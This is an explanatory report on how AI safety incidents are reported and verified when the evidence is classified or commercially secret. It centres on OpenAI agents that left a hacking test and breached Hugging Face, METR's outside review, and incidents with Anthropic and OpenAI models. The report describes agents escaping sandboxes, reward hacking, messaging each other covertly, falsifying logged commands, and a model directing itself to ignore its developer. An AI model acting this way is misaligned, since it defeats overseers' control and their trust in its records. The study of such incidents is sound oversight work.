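# Reporting and Verifying AI Safety Incidents When the Evidence Is Classified or Commercially Secret

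## What is kept secret, and what an incident report is for

An AI incident report describes a failure or near-failure of an AI system, why it happened and what the operator has changed since. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are newer to the practice. They also have difficulty proving what happened, because the evidence, such as logs, model details and the instructions an AI system received, often belongs to a government or a company with reasons to keep it secret.

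In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models under test had left their test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar events might have occurred. In October, three US agencies responded with voluntary guidance on preparing for and reporting such incidents.

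### Five kinds of secrecy

At least five kinds of secrecy can cover the records of an AI failure, and they work quite differently. The table describes each one as it applies in the United States.

| Kind | Who imposes it | Who may lift it | What someone who breaks it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An official with authority to classify | That official, a successor, a supervisor or an official with delegated authority | Prison under some statutes; loss of clearance and job |
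| Controlled technical data | The State or Commerce Department, through export control rules | The same department, by granting a licence | Fines, and prison for wilful violations |
| Trade secret | The company that owns it | The company; a court can compel limited disclosure | A lawsuit, and prison for theft |
| Legal privilege | A client who seeks legal advice in confidence | The client; a court in narrow exceptions | Professional discipline, for a lawyer |
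| Dangerous details | Whoever holds them, usually the developer | The same holder, often once a repair exists | Often nothing, unless another kind of secrecy or a contract also applies |

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The main American rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold: the official has the authority to classify it; the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced; it falls into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence methods and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security; and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. The classification level is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret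 if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

For AI, the condition about ownership and control probably matters most. A developer's logs of its own tests on its own servers do not become classified merely because they are alarming, but logs of the same model failing during work for a military customer may be classified. A contractor that believes it has produced information that needs to be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Some statutes also provide for secrecy separately from the order. The Congressional Research Service (2006) lists the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers information about nuclear energy and weapons, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government declare a patent application secret.

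Several classification rules make it easier to write an honest incident report. No official may classify information to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified. If only a small portion is classified, they must, whenever practicable, move it to a classified addendum or find another way to let the rest circulate. An incident report could be split this way. People who lawfully hold the information may also challenge its classification, with protection against retribution and a right of appeal to an interagency panel.

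These protections are weaker than they may seem. Only people who already have access can use the challenge procedure, and an official who wanted to hide a mistake would hardly give that as the reason if a legitimate category were available. Other rules work against disclosure. A leak does not declassify information, so an agency may have to keep treating it as secret after newspapers have printed it. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if the combination reveals something new, and a database of small AI failures in military systems could well meet that test. If an official cannot settle on an earlier date, classification normally lasts ten years and can last 25, but lessons about a particular AI model go out of date much sooner.

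Disclosing classified information is not always a crime. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a policy research group, describes a patchwork of statutes that outlaw some disclosures in some circumstances and leave prosecutors much discretion. The best known is the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects national defence information. Section 798 of title 18 of the US Code, *Disclosure of classified information* (2022), covers codes and ciphers, among other things, and carries up to ten years in prison. Someone who isn't prosecuted can still face civil and administrative penalties, which the Congressional Research Service surveyed in *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023).

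Controlled technical data is unclassified technical information that nobody may share with foreign persons without an export licence. Sharing can include showing it to a foreign colleague in an American office, so the rule limits who may take part in an investigation as well as what the investigators may publish.

A trade secret is information whose commercial value depends on secrecy and which its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method or the design of a monitoring system could qualify. No official has to approve a trade secret, which makes trade secrecy the most flexible of the five. A company can show its secrets to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. It can also decline to volunteer them without explaining why, whereas an official may not classify information to avoid embarrassment.

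Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It matters here because lawyers get involved early in the response to an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, lists outside counsel among those who may help a developer respond, along with forensic consultants who help find the root cause. If the lawyers commission the forensic work, the company may try to claim legal protection for the results. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. A court can therefore order a company to produce its logs, but the company may be able to withhold the clearest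 written explanation of them.

Dangerous details are facts that would help someone cause harm, such as the working steps of an attack or an unrepaired weakness in software that thousands of organisations use. No single statute defines the category, and the developer usually decides what to withhold. In such cases, security researchers customarily tell the product's maker first and publish after the repair. Outsiders can rarely test a claim that details are dangerous, so a company could make one when its real concern is commercial.

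One log file can fall under several of these headings at once. If a developer waives its trade secrets, the military customer's classification still applies, and the developer's privilege remains even if an agency declassifies its part.

### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near misses

Since autumn 2026 the US government has written "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the president's order to 29 September. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order does not change statutes, federal agencies follow it unevenly,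 and California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching official records needs both terms.

The October guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). The guidance defines a control incident (an "SI control incident" in the original wording) as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator imposed. An agent here is an AI system that can act on its own in pursuit of a goal. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and may serve to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The event can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

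An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page (a technique called prompt injection) and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

The older federal definition, which the agencies quote for comparison, describes a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The agencies say that a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a system or information as its target. An AI agent that breaks into another company's server unasked causes both. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers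 that make up the trained model, causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that moves machinery without authority may cause a control incident without any break-in.

Officials began to make this distinction recently. An earlier CISA exercise, as SecurityWeek described it, defined AI incidents by threats to the AI system, connected systems and the information they store. In May 2026, the NIST computer scientist Alex Nelson still matched the agency's working definition to AI as "victim or target" in the slides for *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A NIST workshop that month drew more than 400 participants. The resulting report, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The change matters because a company that starts by looking for an attacker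 may find nothing to report when its own agent caused the incident.

The definition also makes control incidents hard to verify when the evidence is secret. Establishing that nobody instructed an action requires reading the agent's instructions and everything else it took in, and establishing that the action breached an implicit limit requires knowing what the operator intended. An outside victim who notices a strange login can recognise a cybersecurity incident from its own records, but needs evidence held by the developer or its customer to tell whether it was also a control incident.

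A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal reporting, because broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so its position calls for some caution, but its worry about volume is fair. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses to detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It also shows that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have occurred. A voluntary channel could meet the need if companies used it. A near miss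 usually leaves no victim to warn and less to punish, so reporting one is useful mainly for what can be learned from it.

### Three purposes of a report

People want incident reports to warn those at risk, hold someone responsible, and prevent a repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's brief separates three activities along roughly similar lines. Incident response aims to contain the incident in real time. Incident reporting goes to an authority within a set period and serves oversight. Information sharing runs continuously among many parties so that they can learn. The Forum warns against deadlines that assume the analysis of causes is finished, because they lead to premature and unreliable reports. This is a good reason to send the warning separately, before anyone knows the cause.

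An invented case shows how much the purposes differ. A developer is testing an agent that orders spare parts for an air force. The contract is classified and the agent's design is a trade secret. The agent is told to place only dummy orders, but it finds a live account with a civilian supplier, places forty real orders and deletes them from the log used to monitor it.

| Purpose | Audience | Facts the audience needs | Facts that can stay secret |
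|---|---|---|---|
| Warn those at risk | The supplier, within hours | Which account placed false orders, and between what times | The customer, the model, the cause |
| Hold someone responsible | A few officials with clearances, over months | Who left the account within reach, whether any alarm sounded, who ignored it; the full logs and the contract | From the public, nearly everything except the finding |
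| Prevent a repeat | Other developers, once the cause is clear | The agent altered the log that its monitor relied on; a copy beyond its reach would have exposed the deletion | The company, the customer, the parts |

The supplier doesn't need the contract, and the other developers don't need the name of the engineer who forgot the account. Most of the secret material matters only to the officials who decide who was responsible, and there are few enough of them to be given clearances.

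In real cases, the lesson cannot always be separated from the secret. If the forty orders were for a part that fits only one type of aircraft, the supplier would learn something about the air force's stocks even from the warning. Anonymity gives little protection in a small industry. The Forum piloted its sharing agreement among just six companies, and people at the other five might guess whose agent it was. And if the fault lay in how the developer trained the model, rather than in where a log was placed, the lesson and the trade secret would be the same information.

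The three audiences also differ in what they can check. The supplier can compare the warning with its own order book in a few minutes. The other developers have no such record, and members of the public, who learn only whom the officials found responsible, can check even less.

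## What makes a report credible when the evidence stays secret

Readers of an incident report are asked to believe four claims: that the event happened as described, that nothing material is missing, that the stated cause is right, and that the repair works. The evidence for each claim tends to be in a different place. The supplier in the spare-parts example could confirm the event from its own records, but it could not tell whether the agent had placed false orders elsewhere, why it placed any, or whether the developer's repair would expose the next attempt.

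The real case with the fullest public record is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside reviewer all published accounts, so readers can see which claims outsiders could check and which they had to take on trust.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an intrusion into part of the company's production systems by an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models or datasets and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know whose agents had carried it out.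 They considered two possibilities, both of which turned out to be wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, and a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The company wrote that the models had left the test environment because they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It did not say how many agents took part, when the intrusion began, or whether anyone at OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble.

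*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed what the public could not yet judge, including how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before and how OpenAI would restart its tests. By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). At the end of the month, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, and OpenAI published an accompanying update of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026).

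OpenAI published its full account on 26 August in a technical report, along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, published an outside review the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the review. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

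By then OpenAI had answered most of the questions Arnold and Llerena had listed, but it was still the only source for many of the answers.

### Which claims outsiders could check

Nobody seriously disputes that the break-in happened or that OpenAI's agents carried it out, because two companies held separate records that matched. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. It had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account. The companies made this comparison within a day, and neither had to publish a log.

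Hugging Face's records could not show whether anyone had told the agents to attack, so outsiders depended on METR, which saw the agents' instructions. Those instructions told each agent to solve its task by one specified route and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents also received requests and assignments from one another, which they may have treated as instructions, but no person had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

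A second break-in in the same episode has no such confirmation. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. No victim outside the company had logs of this, and OpenAI had set METR's review period to end on 13 July, so readers know about the break-in only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Establishing that a report is complete is harder than establishing that an incident occurred. On 28 July, OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. There is no reason to doubt this, but in August the company added that a different internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Someone who had read only the July statement could easily have concluded that the next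 product line had nothing to do with the affair.

The August documents also contained the facts most awkward for OpenAI. In late May, an internal team had seen instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the unsanctioned message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

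No outsider could have supplied these facts or noticed that they were missing from the first statement. Including them makes the August account more believable, because companies rarely invent evidence that they were slow. It doesn't prove that the list is complete, and METR could not vouch for that because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope.

Within its scope, METR tested whether it had all the relevant transcripts, using a method that could also work on secret material. OpenAI staff first searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of agents' actions and reasoning. After METR objected that the selection had gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had accessed the message board and shared 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages from the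 board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that it had slightly over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

Like the matching credentials, this check works because two records of one event should agree, and anything missing from one leaves something unexplained in the other. It is weaker in one respect, because OpenAI supplied both records. METR had no direct access to the company's systems and could only ask for more data.

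OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR stated on the first page that, except where the text noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore learned whether the missing material mattered from someone who had seen it. This arrangement depends on the reviewer's independence, which METR acknowledged was under strain. The reviewers wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions.

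OpenAI had nearly all the logs and still got the cause partly wrong at first. In July, it said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded they mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer. In its August summary, OpenAI agreed that most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about deadlines that force an early verdict on causes therefore seems sensible.

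OpenAI's later explanation named reward hacking (completing a task in an unintended way to earn a higher score), persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency of agents to adopt one another's goals. By OpenAI's count, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR separately found that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, which supports part of this explanation. It also cited an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited as intended.

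It is harder to verify why this particular model went so far. OpenAI published charts in which complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run. METR did not investigate training, and OpenAI redacted some context about how the model was trained and used, saying it was intellectual property. METR also could not question the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a prudent response to a model that had just broken into another company, but it removed the most direct way to test an explanation of the model's behaviour.

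Anthropic gave outsiders somewhat more evidence to examine when it reassessed earlier incidents involving its own models in September. To test whether the model had simply mistaken a real system for a simulated one, the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

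Even full access to the records would not have answered every question about OpenAI's agents, because some of the agents had tampered with them. METR found clear evidence of falsified commands in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious trials, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR used AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught them making a number of errors and noticed no lies, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had lied.

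The fourth claim, that the repair works, has the least outside support, and the history of the incident gives some reason for caution. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service, removed the shared credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the public internet again. A report written on 6 July could have described real repairs in good faith and still been wrong about whether they were enough.

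OpenAI made the stronger claim in August that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company also wrote that it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If those improvements are part of the system now in use, catching the July incident is an easy test, and passing it is weak evidence that the system would catch a new kind of incident. METR's scope excluded the planned repairs and the effectiveness of safeguards. A better test would let outsiders attack the repaired system without telling the people who monitor it.

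### Three delays

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 drew a different complaint, which was that the basic facts took too long to come out. Few people doubted the facts themselves.

In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one dated from May and 19 from August, and that the department processed none of them.

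In the other case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

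Hoefer points out that such a case involves several time intervals. Three are consecutive delays: from the event to its detection, from detection to notifying those affected, and from that notice to publication. Anthropic detected its cases in late September, so some of the intervals below are approximate.

| Event | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
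| Breach of Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| First visa application, May | Four to five months | One to two weeks | 1 day |
| 19 visa applications, August | Three to nine weeks | One to two weeks | 1 day |
| False police tip, 18 July | About ten weeks | One to two weeks | 2 days |

The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. The company could fairly be held accountable for the week or two it then took to call the police, but the larger failure was that nobody had been reading the records of what the model did on live websites.

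The White House responded by demanding that AI companies "immediately disclose" incidents, and called the process "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply. Such a demand can shorten the second and third delays, but it does not shorten the first, between the event and its detection, which was by far the longest in every row of the table. It may even lengthen the first delay, because if the deadline is counted from detection, a company that searches its logs less often has fewer deadlines to meet. Reports would be easier to judge if each gave the dates of the event, the detection, the notice and the publication, so that readers could see how long each delay lasted.

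Even the date of detection can depend on whose knowledge counts. The eight days in the first row run from the start of the intrusion to the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Someone at the company had seen related behaviour in late May, six weeks before the breach, but the people responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July.

Secrecy often justifies a long third delay, because publication may have to wait for a repair or a declassification decision. It can occasionally justify a long second delay, if the warning itself would reveal secret information. It is a poor excuse for a long first delay, because a developer can read its own logs even when they are secret.

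### Six incidents out of how many?

On 16 September OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for disclosing future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, summarised them:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
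- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and to invent missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers through an internal OpenAI service.
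- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, although their instructions limited them to local files.

The oldest of these events dated from October 2025 and took about 11 months to reach the public. Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually involving other companies, will take longer. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details on any track. Employees who think a case should be published but are overruled by colleagues can take it to senior leaders.

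Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed. The short deadlines are a real commitment, but outsiders cannot see when an employee flags a case or the reasons for choosing a track, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI has met the deadlines. They also cannot distinguish a slow case on the third track from one that someone has quietly dropped.

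Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Six detailed cases reveal little about a total that large. They may be the worst, the most instructive, the easiest to explain or the least embarrassing. It would still be unfair to conclude that OpenAI was hiding the rest, because the larger figure covers more than one company, and an event under investigation may turn out to be harmless, a duplicate or a false alarm.

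A developer could fix much of this without revealing secrets. It could publish how many events it had reviewed, how many fell into each severity class, and the rule it used to choose which ones to describe. An outside reviewer could then draw a random sample of the events the developer did not describe, much as METR did with the messages, and report whether they had been classified by severity correctly.

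### Where credibility comes from

A company's reputation helps make its report credible, but the cases above suggest that four things help more: someone who can contradict the account, an inspector with access, evidence that nobody can alter afterwards, and a penalty for concealment.

Having someone who can contradict the account is the easiest of these and often the best. OpenAI could hardly have understated the damage to Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had its own log. In the visa case, Anthropic's published report gave no details about the government agencies involved apart from the Philadelphia police. A State Department official told reporters how many applications there had been, which required no access to Anthropic's secrets.

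This support is missing when there is no outside victim, as in most of OpenAI's six incidents, or when the victim has not noticed, as in Philadelphia. It is weaker when the victim has reasons to stay on good terms with the developer. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities, and Hugging Face's chief executive supplied a warm quotation for OpenAI's announcement. There is no sign that Hugging Face softened its findings, and its long post-mortem suggests it did not, but a small supplier that depended on the developer for most of its income might. If the victim is a military or intelligence agency, the law may forbid it to say anything.

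An inspector with access can examine evidence that victims don't see, such as instructions, reasoning and internal alarms. The public then trusts the inspector instead of the company, so it needs to know the terms of the inspection. METR disclosed its terms in unusual detail. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates, requested one of the seven questions and could redact the text. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, argues that such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons but have been too limited in scope to settle some important questions. It recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. That would help most with the third and fourth claims, where OpenAI's account had the least outside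 confirmation.

Evidence is more credible if someone preserves it before anyone knows which version of events will be convenient. Hugging Face's post of 16 July did this to a limited extent by publishing facts five days before OpenAI commented publicly. OpenAI, however, copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have changed the messages but could not rule it out. A copy kept out of the agents' reach from the start would have removed that doubt.

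The federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and preserve evidence, and GovAI wants the rules to specify which data they must keep. Cryptographic methods can prove that a log has not changed without revealing its contents. These measures do not guarantee that the entries were true when the system recorded them. If an agent disguises a command before it reaches the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did, the log will preserve the false entry.

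Penalties for concealment mainly support the second claim, that nothing material is missing. They give a company a reason to include facts that no victim or inspector would otherwise find. How large the penalties must be depends on how likely the facts are to come out anyway.

### When a company gains by reporting

Suppose that a developer knows of an incident that nobody outside has noticed. If it reports, it bears a cost R, made up of legal claims, lost customers, attention from regulators and staff time. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the incident comes to light. Call the chance of that p. Discovery would then bring a fine F for concealment and other losses L, such as lawsuits and damaged trust. The expected cost of silence is p(F + L), so the company gains by reporting only if

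R < p(F + L), which is the same as p > R / (F + L).

If R = 10, F = 1 and L = 49, all in millions of dollars, the company gains by reporting when the chance of discovery, p, exceeds 10/50, or 0.2. If the company risks only the fine, L is zero and it loses by reporting even if discovery is certain, because it would spend $10 million to avoid a $1 million fine.

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

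| Case | R | F | L | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Fine alone | 10 | 1 | 0 | No possible value |
| Cost of reporting halved | 5 | 1 | 49 | 0.10 |
| Fine for concealment raised to 20 | 10 | 20 | 49 | 0.14 |
| Fine of 20 for the incident itself, reported or not | 10 | 20 | 49 | 0.43 |

In this example, halving the cost of reporting does more to encourage reports than multiplying the fine by twenty. This is the basic case for safe harbours, which are legal promises to limit how officials may use a report against the company that made it. In the last row, the company is fined for the incident even if it reports it, so reporting costs R + F for certain and the threshold becomes (R + F) / (F + L). Raising the fine then makes silence more attractive. A legislator who wants reports therefore has to make concealing an incident clearly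 more expensive than the incident itself.

Secrecy affects the calculation mostly through p, the probability of discovery. Once Hugging Face had logs containing an OpenAI server name and had gone to the police, discovery was very likely and staying silent would have been a bad choice. If all the witnesses hold clearances and the law forbids them to talk, p may be tiny. At p = 0.05, with R still at 10 million, reporting would save money only if F + L exceeded 200 million.

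Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the company knows about the incident and that p is fixed. In practice, a company can lower p by keeping fewer logs, and it can avoid the decision by not looking for incidents. The model also doesn't cover the ten weeks before Anthropic noticed the police tip.

The calculation also treats each incident separately. The chance that the Philadelphia police would have traced a tip marked as spam to Anthropic must have been very small, so on these numbers the company should have kept quiet, but it reported the tip. Conscience or a wish to stay on good terms with the government may explain that, but so may the combined risk from many incidents. Suppose a company has 23 similar incidents, each with an independent 1% chance of discovery, and that finding one would lead investigators to the rest. The chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.99²³,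 or about 0.21. If the losses from discovery are still 50 million, the expected loss from staying quiet is about 10.3 million, slightly more than the 10 million cost of a single report covering them all. A company with tens of thousands of events to sort through therefore has more reason to be open than a company with one.

A company can also report selectively, disclosing the event but leaving out the warning that its staff ignored. The omitted fact has its own, usually lower, chance of discovery. R also rises with candour. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. The likely result is a report that is accurate about the event but gives few other details, rather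 like OpenAI's first statement.

A company's decision also involves several people, each with different things to lose. They include the engineer who saw something in May, the manager on call in June and the lawyer who edits the report, and none of them personally bears R or L.

Finally, the calculation counts only the company's own money. Suppose a report costs the company 10 million and saves five competitors 4 million each by warning them of the same flaw. The report would be worth making even if the chance of discovery were zero, but in that case a company that used this formula would not make it.

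## Confidential reporting to a neutral body

A neutral body receives incident reports but has no power to punish the people or companies that send them. It is most useful for incidents that would otherwise stay hidden, where the reporter gains little from reporting but others would gain a lot. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had such bodies for years, and the people now designing one for AI mostly cite aviation.

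### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

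The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. Pilots had reason to avoid it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, the main association of private pilots, quotes a statement that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA agreed to fund the work, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

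NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
4. NASA deletes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
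5. Analysts merge reports of the same event into one record, and the most useful records go into a public database.
6. NASA destroys the originals.

NASA can make the telephone call only because it briefly knows the reporter's name. An anonymous tip line would protect reporters sooner, but nobody could ask them questions. Once NASA has destroyed the originals, it has no name to give to a court, a journalist or the FAA. The FAA circular that sets out the rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge.

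Reporters also get two legal protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one in an enforcement action, and a federal regulation backs this promise. If the FAA hears of the violation some other way, for example from a controller, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
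- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes using the system. Accascina entered restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of a controller's message, making an instruction to stay out sound like a clearance. For a pilot in that position, filing a report has almost no downside and works like insurance in case somebody noticed. It also alerts NASA to a radio problem that could later kill someone.

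NASA passes reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, all with names attached. Its confidential reporting system is therefore for near misses and minor violations. A system with the same rules for AI incidents would probably have excluded the breach of Hugging Face, which had a victim and a police report.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, though it cannot order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said that it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not make out in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that a chart it published did not match the one its controllers used. NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. Most of the other reports are useful only in combination,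 for research, training and a monthly newsletter. NASA says the system also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical stages of a flight.

### Why counting reports does not measure how often something happens

The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the figure for February 2026 was 8,846. Neither number reveals how often pilots make mistakes. The number of reports, N, depends on three things:

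N = E × a × w

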